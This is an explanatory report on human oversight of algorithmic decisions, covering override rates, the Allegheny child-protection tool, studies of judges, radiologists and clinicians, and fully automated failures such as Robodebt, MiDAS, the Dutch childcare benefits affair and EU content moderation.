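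They also lacked a shared idea of what the assistant should do. One tutor realised that he had seen a problem in one conversation and "the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss it, but somebody in charge has to decide what the standard is. They also argue that a better interface can't give reviewers' comments any effect if nothing connects those comments to changes in the system.

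The study shows that people can find oversight pointless even under fairly comfortable conditions. The researchers did not measure whether the tutors read less carefully as the term went on, so the study doesn't show that they began to rubber-stamp. The tutors also had only about three weeks with the new interface, at a time when their own courses were getting busier. A Cigna medical director who signs tens of thousands of refusals a month has far less chance than the tutors of seeing what happens to those decisions, especially if, as in van Terheyden's case, other doctors decide the appeals.

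### Why agreement alone proves little

Critics of human oversight often cite agreement rates, particularly from two European systems. In the 2010s, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire, scored by written rules, to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Officials reportedly changed fewer than one profile in 100. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, using a police questionnaire and a formula weighted by statistical analysis of past cases. Police reportedly kept its risk level about 95 per cent of the time. Both figures are mostly quoted second hand, so they are best treated as approximate.

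Even if these rates are exact, they leave several explanations open. Careful officers would agree with VioGén 95 per cent of the time if it were right that often. The Polish rate is harder to explain this way, because a short questionnaire would have to be right about what help people needed in more than 99 cases out of 100. But officials in both countries fill in the questionnaire themselves, so they may be able to steer the result before it appears, as some American court officers have done, and then be recorded as agreeing. Relating override rates to the number of errors people catch requires a separate calculation that includes how often the system is wrong.

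The time spent on each case is better evidence, at least at the extremes. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if ProPublica's figure is right, reviewers can't have read the record for the typical PxDx claim. Longer times are more ambiguous. A clinician can approve a simple radiation plan quickly for good reasons, and a case can stay open on a screen while the reviewer answers emails. One oncologist in Ehsan and colleagues' study therefore looks for patterns in his own approvals. If he rubber-stamps three cases in a row, he does a review with the AI switched off.

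Records of which files a reviewer opened are stronger evidence than the acceptance rate, because they show whether the reviewer had anything to compare with the system's output. At the Home Office, such records could show whether officials open the documents behind an IPIC recommendation or look only at the recommendation, although someone can open a file without reading it.

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. A hospital could insert a plan that exceeds a dose limit, with a safeguard to keep it from reaching a patient, and an insurer could put a valid claim in a batch of refusals. If reviewers approve nearly all the planted errors, their agreement with the system on real cases is very weak evidence that they are checking its work. If they catch most of them, a 99 per cent agreement rate may be no cause for concern. The planted errors have to resemble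 the system's actual mistakes, and reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual. Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as an error. That is easy for a dose limit, but the statistics tutors could not have been tested this way because nobody had told them what a good answer from the assistant looked like.

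## When people override a system, are they right?

Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to investigate a family, and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers override 300 of the 10,000. If 60 per cent of the overrides are right, the reviewers fix 180 errors and introduce 120, leaving 440. If only 40 per cent are right, they fix 120 errors and introduce 180, leaving 560. Reviewers agree with the system 97 per cent of the time in both cases, so the agreement rate can't show whether they are helping.

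With two possible answers, every override either fixes an error or creates one:

errors after review = errors before − overrides × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is hard to achieve when the system is usually correct. Reviewers who overrode 300 decisions at random would correct about 15 errors and leave 770 in total. Reviewers whose overrides are right 40 per cent of the time find errors at eight times that rate, but the system would still make fewer errors without them.

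The threshold for a worthwhile override moves away from a 50% chance of being right if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing a child in danger is four times as bad as investigating a family needlessly, an override that adds an investigation is worthwhile when it has more than a one in five chance of being right. An override that cancels an investigation needs more than a four in five chance. The calculation also changes when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can replace a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one.

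Few organisations know which overrides were right. The strongest field evidence in favour of human review comes from a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decides more than 80 times a day whether to investigate a report about a child's safety. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse as the law defines it. County staff can choose whether to investigate the others, which are mostly about neglect. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. Its developers built it from nearly 77,000 past reports and 800 pieces of information about the families, according to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

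*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the software. One model estimated the chance that a child named in a report would end up in care outside the home, and another the chance that somebody would report the child again. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest score for any child in the report. The county later dropped the second model because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

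A call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's records, runs the tool and makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate, but a supervisor can override the label. The investigator who then visits the family never sees the score, so the investigator's findings are a partly independent check on it.

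### When the scores were wrong

During the tool's first year and a half, a software fault made it miscalculate some scores because some database queries returned zeros instead of real figures, for example about a family's past. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off, and the staff didn't know. The fault created an experiment that no county could ethically have set up with real children. De-Arteaga and her co-authors worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff had seen, in 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

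Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it arrived, but chose differently. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Staff also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that the software labelled mandatory, but 57 per cent of those that had the label only because of the fault. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. They were right to worry about many of the underscored families, since investigators opened a case for more than half of those they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

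This is impressive, but more than half of the false mandatory labels still led to an investigation, and outside the highest scores, staff didn't correct overestimates nearly as well as underestimates. Families with the highest correct scores were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right. That protected children while the fault lasted, but it leaves unclear what the displayed score contributed to decisions in those cases.

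A larger limit is that screeners could detect this kind of error from the file. The fault left information out of the calculation, but the county's records, which screeners had open, still showed the family's history. If a model has the right data but gives too much weight to some of it, the file contains no discrepancy to find. The study also uses the corrected score as its standard for most comparisons, so it mainly shows that people can notice when a model isn't working as designed, and provides much less evidence about whether they are right to disagree with one that is.

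De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had learned to decide without a score, and they ask whether later recruits would do as well. When another team visited the hotline in 2021, at least four of the nine screeners it met had never done the job without the tool. Nobody has repeated the analysis for screeners who started with the tool.

### Did staff make the decisions fairer?

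*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions with what would have happened had the tool decided alone, assuming that every report scoring 15 or more would be investigated. Among children about whom staff had a choice, an estimated 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children would have been investigated under the tool alone, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

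The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as more than one identity number for the same child, and sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran everything and got these results:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
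|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held up. The staff mostly weren't trying to narrow the gap, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Many thought the tool gave high scores to families with long records of using public services, so they discounted the score. Because Black families in the county have more of these records on average, this narrowed the gap.

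Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because nobody designed the tool to run without people. They instead compare staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using reports from 2010 to 2020, and conclude that the tool made them fairer. The racial gap in investigations had been 11 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.3. The gap in children being removed from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so an independent check of the result would be useful.

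These claims can both be true because they have different baselines. The tool can make staff somewhat fairer than they used to be, while staff make the tool much fairer than it would be alone. Cheng and colleagues had reason to consider full automation, since critics fear that a county short of money might one day try it. The size of the tool's own effect is less certain. The gap in the table hardly changes when the county introduces the tool, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors found no significant effect either way. The county's 2024 summary cites a 46 per cent reduction from an earlier version of Rittenhouse's study, but the published figures imply 30 per cent.

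A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because children in one group may really be in more danger. Rittenhouse and her co-authors estimate that before the tool, staff were 8.8 to 10.5 points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment, which means that much of the gap did not reflect a difference in danger. After the tool was introduced, needless investigations and missed cases became less common for both groups, judged by which children the authorities later removed from their homes.

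Cheng's team learned much less about accuracy. They first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff for 46.5 per cent. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and staff for 50.4 per cent. The researchers withdrew their conclusion and now say the data can't settle which is more accurate. This is a warning for anyone who wants to apply the override calculation to real records, because changing which reports counted was enough to reverse the result.

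The figures are also low partly because a decision to investigate counted as right only if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months. If an investigator visited and arranged help, and the family recovered, the decision counted as a mistake.

A randomised experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, avoids some of these problems. The economists Grimon and Mills showed child protection workers a risk score for a random selection of reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers could see the score. Injuries are a better measure than removals because the agency itself decides which children to remove. *Better Together?* (2025), a later paper, found that access to the score also reduced racial disparities among low-risk children, although only about 4 per cent of the children in that county's system are Black.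 The results suggested that the score freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegation. Workers did better with the score than without it, but the experiment didn't test how the score would have done without workers.

### What the screeners knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the Allegheny hotline, observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors to see how they decided when to disagree with the system.

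In one case the score was high, apparently because the calculation included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and found no other sign of immediate danger, so staff overrode the tool. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The tool had no data about the visit, and staff decided to investigate. Screeners also recognised what they called retaliation reports, in which separated parents keep reporting each other. Each new report can raise the score, even if the child is safe.

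The tool had information about allegations only in broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". The screeners had heard the caller and could ask who was calling, why they were calling now, and whether an old criminal record still mattered for a parent who had been out of trouble for ten years.

However, the same fieldwork shows staff disagreeing with the tool for mistaken reasons. The county told them very little about how it worked, partly to stop them from gaming it, so they made up theories. They ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed, and they bet on what the score would be. Many of their guesses were good. But they believed that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when additional children lowered it. A screener who marks down a large family's score because she thinks the children inflated it is therefore correcting in the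 wrong direction. Some staff also thought the tool still counted welfare payments, which it had stopped doing in 2018.

Some staff also said they went along with high scores against their own judgment because an analytics team monitored how often they disagreed. The override rate therefore reflects both what staff believed and how much disagreement they thought would be tolerated.

Kawakami and her co-authors watched 21 recommendations and decisions that involved the tool, and nobody followed up on what happened to the children. The examples make it plausible that screeners had relevant information, but can't show that most overrides were right.

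### Judges, managers and radiologists

Studies that score people's overrides have often found them to be worse than the system's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

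Bail is hard to study because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released. The estimates rely on differences between judges, so the exact percentages depend on the method. But the difference between judges seems more informative than the average. The successful judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to a striking event. Hearing about a recent violent incident, for example, gives a judge information the algorithm doesn't have, but may lead to a worse decision.

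Overrides can also make a system less fair, unlike in Allegheny. A bail reform in Kentucky set a default based on risk scores. Judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to research by Alex Albright described in Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026).

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar problem among managers at 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Some managers often hired people with weaker results while applicants with better ones were available. Managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the applicants were similar. If these managers had been spotting talent that the test missed, their recruits should have stayed at least as long as other managers'. Length of stay is a large part of what an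 employer might want in jobs with high turnover, though not all of it.

The radiology evidence explains how someone with useful knowledge can still misuse a machine's advice. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest x-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also got the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

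The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, also helped the radiologists. They therefore had useful information of their own, but failed to combine it properly with the AI's predictions.

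Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came partly from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds that a patient has a disease, and a shadow on the x-ray moves her to 3 to 1 in favour. The AI also arrives at 3 to 1. If its evidence is entirely separate from hers, she should multiply the two and conclude 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If it is responding to the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

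Radiologists can do worse after seeing the AI's prediction if they count the same evidence twice. Giving the prediction too little weight, by itself, only wastes some of its value. Unless training can correct these habits, Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. That is uncomfortable for hospitals that buy AI expecting a doctor to check it. But the experiment used one algorithm and old cases, and radiologists who use a tool every day may learn when to trust it.

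### Newer experiments

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee and colleagues tested whether arbitrary features of a model affect people's decisions, using the 2021–22 admissions season at a selective American university. They built two models with similar overall accuracy, trained on slightly different past data. Each predicted an applicant's chance of admission and gave a score from 1 to 10. The two models' scores differed for more than 70 per cent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random.

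Applicants who happened to get the higher of two models' scores were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the scores were far apart. This is good for applicants who got the lower score, but it's less clear that it reflects good oversight. Officers may have weighed the score against the essays and references and found that it added little, or they may have barely looked at it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also wasn't meant to show whether officers admitted the right people, since there is no agreed answer to check against.

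Two medical experiments have known correct answers. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer 395 times and were right in 379 of those cases. They rejected it 104 times and were right in 33. More senior clinicians did better than junior residents, but every group was wrong in more than half of its rejections. Professors were right in 11 of 26 and senior residents in 14 of 30, which leaves junior residents with 8 of 48.

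Because there were several possible diseases, some of the 71 failed rejections may have replaced one wrong answer with another, so the two-answer formula can't be applied directly to these figures. They still suggest that clinicians who disagreed with this AI should usually have accepted its answer. However, the clinicians were judging images and had no patient to question, so they lacked much of the information that might justify an override in a clinic.

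*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested the opposite problem, accepting wrong advice. When physicians saw an incorrect AI suggestion, they made the same incorrect diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57 per cent. The AI also ran in the background of other consultations, where physicians couldn't see it, and they still made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 cases, or 40 per cent. Some of the 29 errors would therefore probably have happened without the AI. The difference of 17 points was not statistically significant, so the AI may have added many errors or hardly any.

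If people tend to go wrong on the same cases as the system, human review catches fewer errors than the reviewers' overall accuracy would suggest. A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time might catch nearly all of a system's errors or almost none, depending on which cases they get wrong.

### What makes an override likely to be right

Reviewers do best when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The Allegheny screeners had heard the caller, and Agarwal's radiologists improved when they saw the clinical history. But extra information can also mislead. Much of what a hiring manager learns in an interview, for example, may have little to do with how long the applicant will stay. It would help to ask reviewers to write down the specific fact behind an override, such as "the father is in jail," rather than "I have a bad feeling about this one," so that a colleague can check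 it.

Reviewers also need to be able to see the error in the information they have. The fault in Pittsburgh left a family's real history in the file, so reviewers could catch the error by reading carefully. But a risk score that is slightly too high because of how the model weighs someone's age looks the same as a correct one. People's ability to catch the first kind of error doesn't show that they can catch the second.

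Feedback is the weakest part of most of these arrangements. Rittenhouse and her co-authors note that Allegheny's screeners did not find out what happened to families after making their recommendation, so they had little chance to learn which of their hunches were good. Judges and hiring managers get feedback only on the people they release or hire. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can't hear about a detained one who would have behaved well. Similarly, a manager never sees how the people she turned away would have performed.

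Early experience with a system can also lead people to trust it too much. In the 2023 mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Telling people about outcomes may not correct this, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

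On this reading, the Allegheny and bail studies don't contradict each other. People seem fairly good at noticing when a system has missing or false information about a case, but much less good at improving on its predictions when its information is sound. The evidence for the second claim is stronger because it comes from studies that measured outcomes in several professions, while the evidence for the first comes largely from one software fault in one county.

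### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Everything so far treats a decision as a prediction that turns out right or wrong, but the Allegheny staff often didn't see their job that way. The tool estimated what might happen over two years, while the staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring staff on the tool's targets to judging a player "at a game they are not actually playing".

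In one case that Cheng's team observed, a family got the maximum score of 20. The child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation and wanted to close the report. The score may have been a good prediction, but it wasn't enough to decide what the county should do.

Sometimes people override an accurate prediction because they care about something besides accuracy. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges were lenient towards young defendants whose scores were high, according to research that Lee and colleagues summarise. Young people reoffend more often, so their leniency probably made the judges' decisions worse as predictions. But a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, and a sentence is partly about blame.

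People also have an interest in explaining their circumstances to somebody before a decision that could change their lives. A mother whose former partner keeps reporting her may belong to a group with a high average risk, but she can still object that nobody asked about him. This is a reason for review even if listening to her doesn't make the county's decisions more accurate on average.

It is a reason for reviews in which the affected person is heard, however. The Allegheny screener usually hears from the person making the report, and the family gets to speak only when an investigator visits. An official who only checks a score against a file hasn't heard from anyone. Listening can also harm somebody else, such as a child whom the county leaves in danger because a parent was persuasive. An organisation that justifies its reviewers on these grounds should be able to say when the affected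 person gets to speak and what the reviewer is allowed to do in response.

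## Where is there no human at all?

At the Allegheny hotline, a supervisor can overrule any score before it affects a family. In other systems, a case may never reach a person, and this happens in three ways. Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without a human decision. Under selective review, a person decides only the cases the system selects. Under review on appeal, a person looks at a case only after someone affected complains. Hidden workers may handle exceptions, but they matter here only if they could have changed the decision before it took effect.

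### The claims that no reviewer opens

Selective review is the easiest of the three to mistake for full human oversight, because the organisation does have reviewers. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) analyse what they call multi-stage profiling, in which automated and manual steps follow one another and may affect people differently. They note that a process can have adequate human input in general and still be fully automated for some people. MultiCo's recruitment worked roughly like this, since most applicants below the threshold never reached a manager.

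Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 have a problem. Its system flags 2,000 claims for review, and these include 600 of the problems. The other 400 lie among 98,000 claims that no reviewer opens. Reviewers who spot nine in ten of the problems put in front of them will find 540. Perfect reviewers will find 600, and no amount of extra time or training will get them any further:

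share of all problems found = share of problems flagged × share of those that reviewers catch

To reach the other 400, the agency has to lower the threshold or review some unflagged claims. Only about one unflagged claim in 245 has a problem, so a random sample of 1,000 would turn up about four. That is too few to recover most of the missing cases, but it gives the agency a rough estimate of how many there are. The randomly chosen requests that the DWP mixes in with flagged ones could provide such an estimate.

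How much the 400 matter depends on what counts as a "problem". If it is fraud, the agency loses money, but if it is an underpayment, 400 people receive less than they are owed and may never find out. Meanwhile, 1,400 people whose claims were fine have to wait for a review.

Selection can also harm someone before any official has decided anything. A Dutch court considered this in a case about SyRI, a government system that produced risk reports on people who might be committing fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report significantly affected the person it concerned, although it had no legal effect. The court did not decide whether this was an automated decision.

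### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services divided their yearly income from tax records by 26, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains. If the average didn't match what a person had reported, the system raised a debt.

An imaginary shop worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. The system divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. Anyone who looked at her payslips would see the mistake.

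Compliance officers used to do this checking by investigating discrepancies and contacting the people involved. They got through about 20,000 files a year, according to passages quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The automated scheme handled about as many in a week. Its online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to the official inquiry, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

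The department passed the checking on to the people it accused. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reports the acting ombudsman's finding that the system had shifted complex fact-finding from the department to the individual. The scheme covered benefits paid as far back as 2010–11, so the shop worker might have to find payslips several years old. The letters did not explain the basis for the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so she might not realise that she needed them.

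Some people appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The government stopped averaging in November 2019 and wiped the debts in 2020. By then, Information Age reports, 526,000 people had received debt notices. The royal commission delivered its findings in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

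### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan went further and automated accusations of fraud. Its $47 million unemployment benefits system, MiDAS, launched in late 2013. A law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), a state report described the system as designed to run "without human intervention".

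The state's Auditor General found that MiDAS approved and paid people's benefits, then reversed its own approvals. A worker who had done nothing wrong could therefore receive money, later be accused of obtaining it by misrepresentation, and face a demand to repay it. The system also worked through old cases, some from 2007, so the accusation might concern a job she had lost six years before. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports another audit finding that the agency had not notified people properly in 2014, which left them unable to appeal in time. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

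From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS made fraud findings with no human backup. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that when the state reviewed some of the findings from this period, 93 per cent were wrong. The auditor had found almost the same error rate among appeals, only 8 per cent of which confirmed the fraud. The appeals figure is weak evidence by itself because innocent people are more likely to appeal, but the state's review makes it much more credible.

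Government Technology reports that about 28,000 other fraud findings involved some human work. Their error rate was lower, though still significant. This suggests that people helped, but the comparison is rough because the cases that reached staff may have been different to begin with.

The agency said that, from autumn 2015, employees would double-check the system's findings, and the state agreed to broader reforms in 2017. According to University of Michigan (2024), about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

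### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Heikkilä reported in Politico that one of them, Chermaine Leysner, received a bill for more than €100,000 in 2012. "I thought, 'Don't worry, this is a big mistake,'" Leysner said. The ordeal took nine years of her life, during which she suffered depression and burnout and separated from her children's father.

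The affair is well known as an algorithm scandal, and the tax authority did use a machine learning model to score benefit applications by their risk of containing errors or fraud. Officials then reviewed those with high scores. But according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021), the authority used the model from April 2013 to July 2020, so it cannot have caused Leysner's original bill. Her case is better evidence of how harshly officials were already treating parents when the authority introduced the model.

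The model changed who came under suspicion. It learned on its own which signals indicated risk, and it gave high scores to people on low incomes while people on high incomes escaped inspection. Some of the wealthier applicants presumably made mistakes too, and those mistakes correspond to the 400 problems in the unopened claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed the high scorers did not learn why the model had picked them. Such an official can check an application for errors but cannot tell whether the person is under suspicion for a good reason.

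This process involved many people, unlike those in Australia and Michigan. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and law", 2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, examined the government's wider fraud policy, including its discriminatory risk profiles. It found that agencies such as the tax authority had acted unlawfully and that the courts had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The model replaced officials only in choosing whom to examine. Adding another official at the end would probably have achieved little, since the existing ones were enforcing a policy that treated parents as fraudsters.

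### What fixed rules can show

Of these three systems, only the Dutch one clearly learned from data. Robodebt applied fixed rules, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said it was "not technically an AI system". Public descriptions of MiDAS suggest that it also used preset rules. Neither case can show how a learned model drifts or how hard its scores are to explain.

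They can still show what happens after the output appears, when there is nobody to stop it. Someone who receives a demand for money faces the same deadline whether simple arithmetic or a neural network produced it. Robodebt also shows that even an easily detectable mistake can persist. Anyone with a calculator could have found the fault in averaging, and several tribunal members did, yet it lasted about four years. A learned model's mistakes are probably harder to find because they may follow no simple pattern. Mistakes in fixed rules have the advantage of being easier to correct afterwards, because the same mistake affects every similar case and one ruling against it should settle them all.

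### Removing posts by the hundred million

The largest public record of decisions made without people comes from online platforms. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must give users a reason when they remove or restrict content, and send a copy to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. The database recorded 3.8 billion such decisions from 367 platforms over six months in 2026. The platforms marked 43 per cent of them, or about 1.6 billion, as fully automated.

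TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. The company reported 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

The 43 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because each platform labels its own decisions. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the platforms' separate transparency reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99 per cent of its decisions as partially automated but claimed very high levels of full automation in its report. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, although it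 supposedly dealt with almost all the content on the day it was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. TikTok's automation figures were relatively consistent. The Commission discussed such inconsistencies with the platforms at a workshop on 2 December 2026.

Platforms also have to report how accurate their automated moderation is. TikTok put its precision at 97.6 per cent for late 2025, so about one in 42 of the items its systems acted on was a mistake. If that rate held for the 98 million automated removals in early 2026, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads. Facebook reported a precision of 96 per cent but a recall of 52 per cent, so by its own measure its systems missed nearly half of what they should have caught. Moderators are unlikely to see the missed posts unless users report them.

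### When it makes sense to have nobody there

The usual defence of full automation is that there are too many decisions for people to make. This is clearly true of checking every upload to a large platform, but less clearly true of removals. If TikTok's 3,738 moderators had shared all 104 million removals over 125 eight-hour working days, each would have had about 220 a day, or a little over two minutes per removal. That would have left no time for other work, including reviewing posts they decided to leave up, so TikTok would need many more moderators. The absence of review is therefore partly a decision about staffing costs, though a platform could also have good reasons not to want people to watch that much disturbing material.

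Speed is a better argument for leaving humans out in some cases. If a spam post waits until tomorrow for a moderator, most of its audience will already have seen it. Other decisions matter too little to justify the wait, though what seems trivial to a platform may matter to the user. Deleting a duplicate advert is minor, but suspending an account someone uses to sell their work could cost them their income.

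Automation can also help the people it makes decisions about. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, even the Robodebt commission accepted that automation, when done well, can make public services faster and decisions more consistent. Someone who needs an advance on a benefit to buy food gains nothing from having an official read a straightforward request. An agency can approve clear cases automatically and leave refusals to people, as the DWP does with advances.

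Automatic approval works only if the approval is final, or at least if the agency accepts responsibility for its own mistakes. MiDAS also approved claims automatically, but then counted some of those approvals as evidence of fraud by the people it had paid. They would have been better off waiting for a human decision than getting money quickly and later owing it back.

### Why appeals catch so little

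Organisations that automate decisions often point out that anyone can appeal, and appeals do correct many mistakes. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms may not decide users' complaints by automated means alone. In two years they reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30 per cent rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people are more likely to challenge bad ones. Platforms make billions of decisions every six months, so users challenged only a small share of them, and nobody knows how many mistakes went unchallenged.

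An appeals process can correct only the decisions that people appeal. If an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and 5 per cent of the patients appeal, the rate Cigna expected, 950 wrong refusals stand even if every appeal succeeds.

People are even less likely to appeal, or to appeal effectively, if they don't know a system made the decision. The Australian shop worker would probably assume an official had examined her income, and she might search her records for her own mistake. If the letter had said that a computer had divided her yearly pay by 26, she could have found the error in a minute. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments disclose when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and publish the rules so independent experts can examine them.

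Knowing about the system isn't always enough, because some mistakes are invisible in a single case. A foreign national who waits longer for a benefit advance can't tell from her own experience that the DWP's model refers non-UK nationals more often. Only somebody who could compare thousands of cases would discover that. People whose posts a platform shows to fewer users without telling them, or whose underpayment no system flags, may not realise there is anything to appeal.

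A person reviewing an appeal also needs evidence. EUbusiness reports that in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. A reviewer of such an appeal sees much the same material as the system did. On 30 November 2026, the Commission legally bound Meta, which owns both platforms, to its commitments to improve complaint handling and gave it four months to carry them out. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, but its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needs to review.

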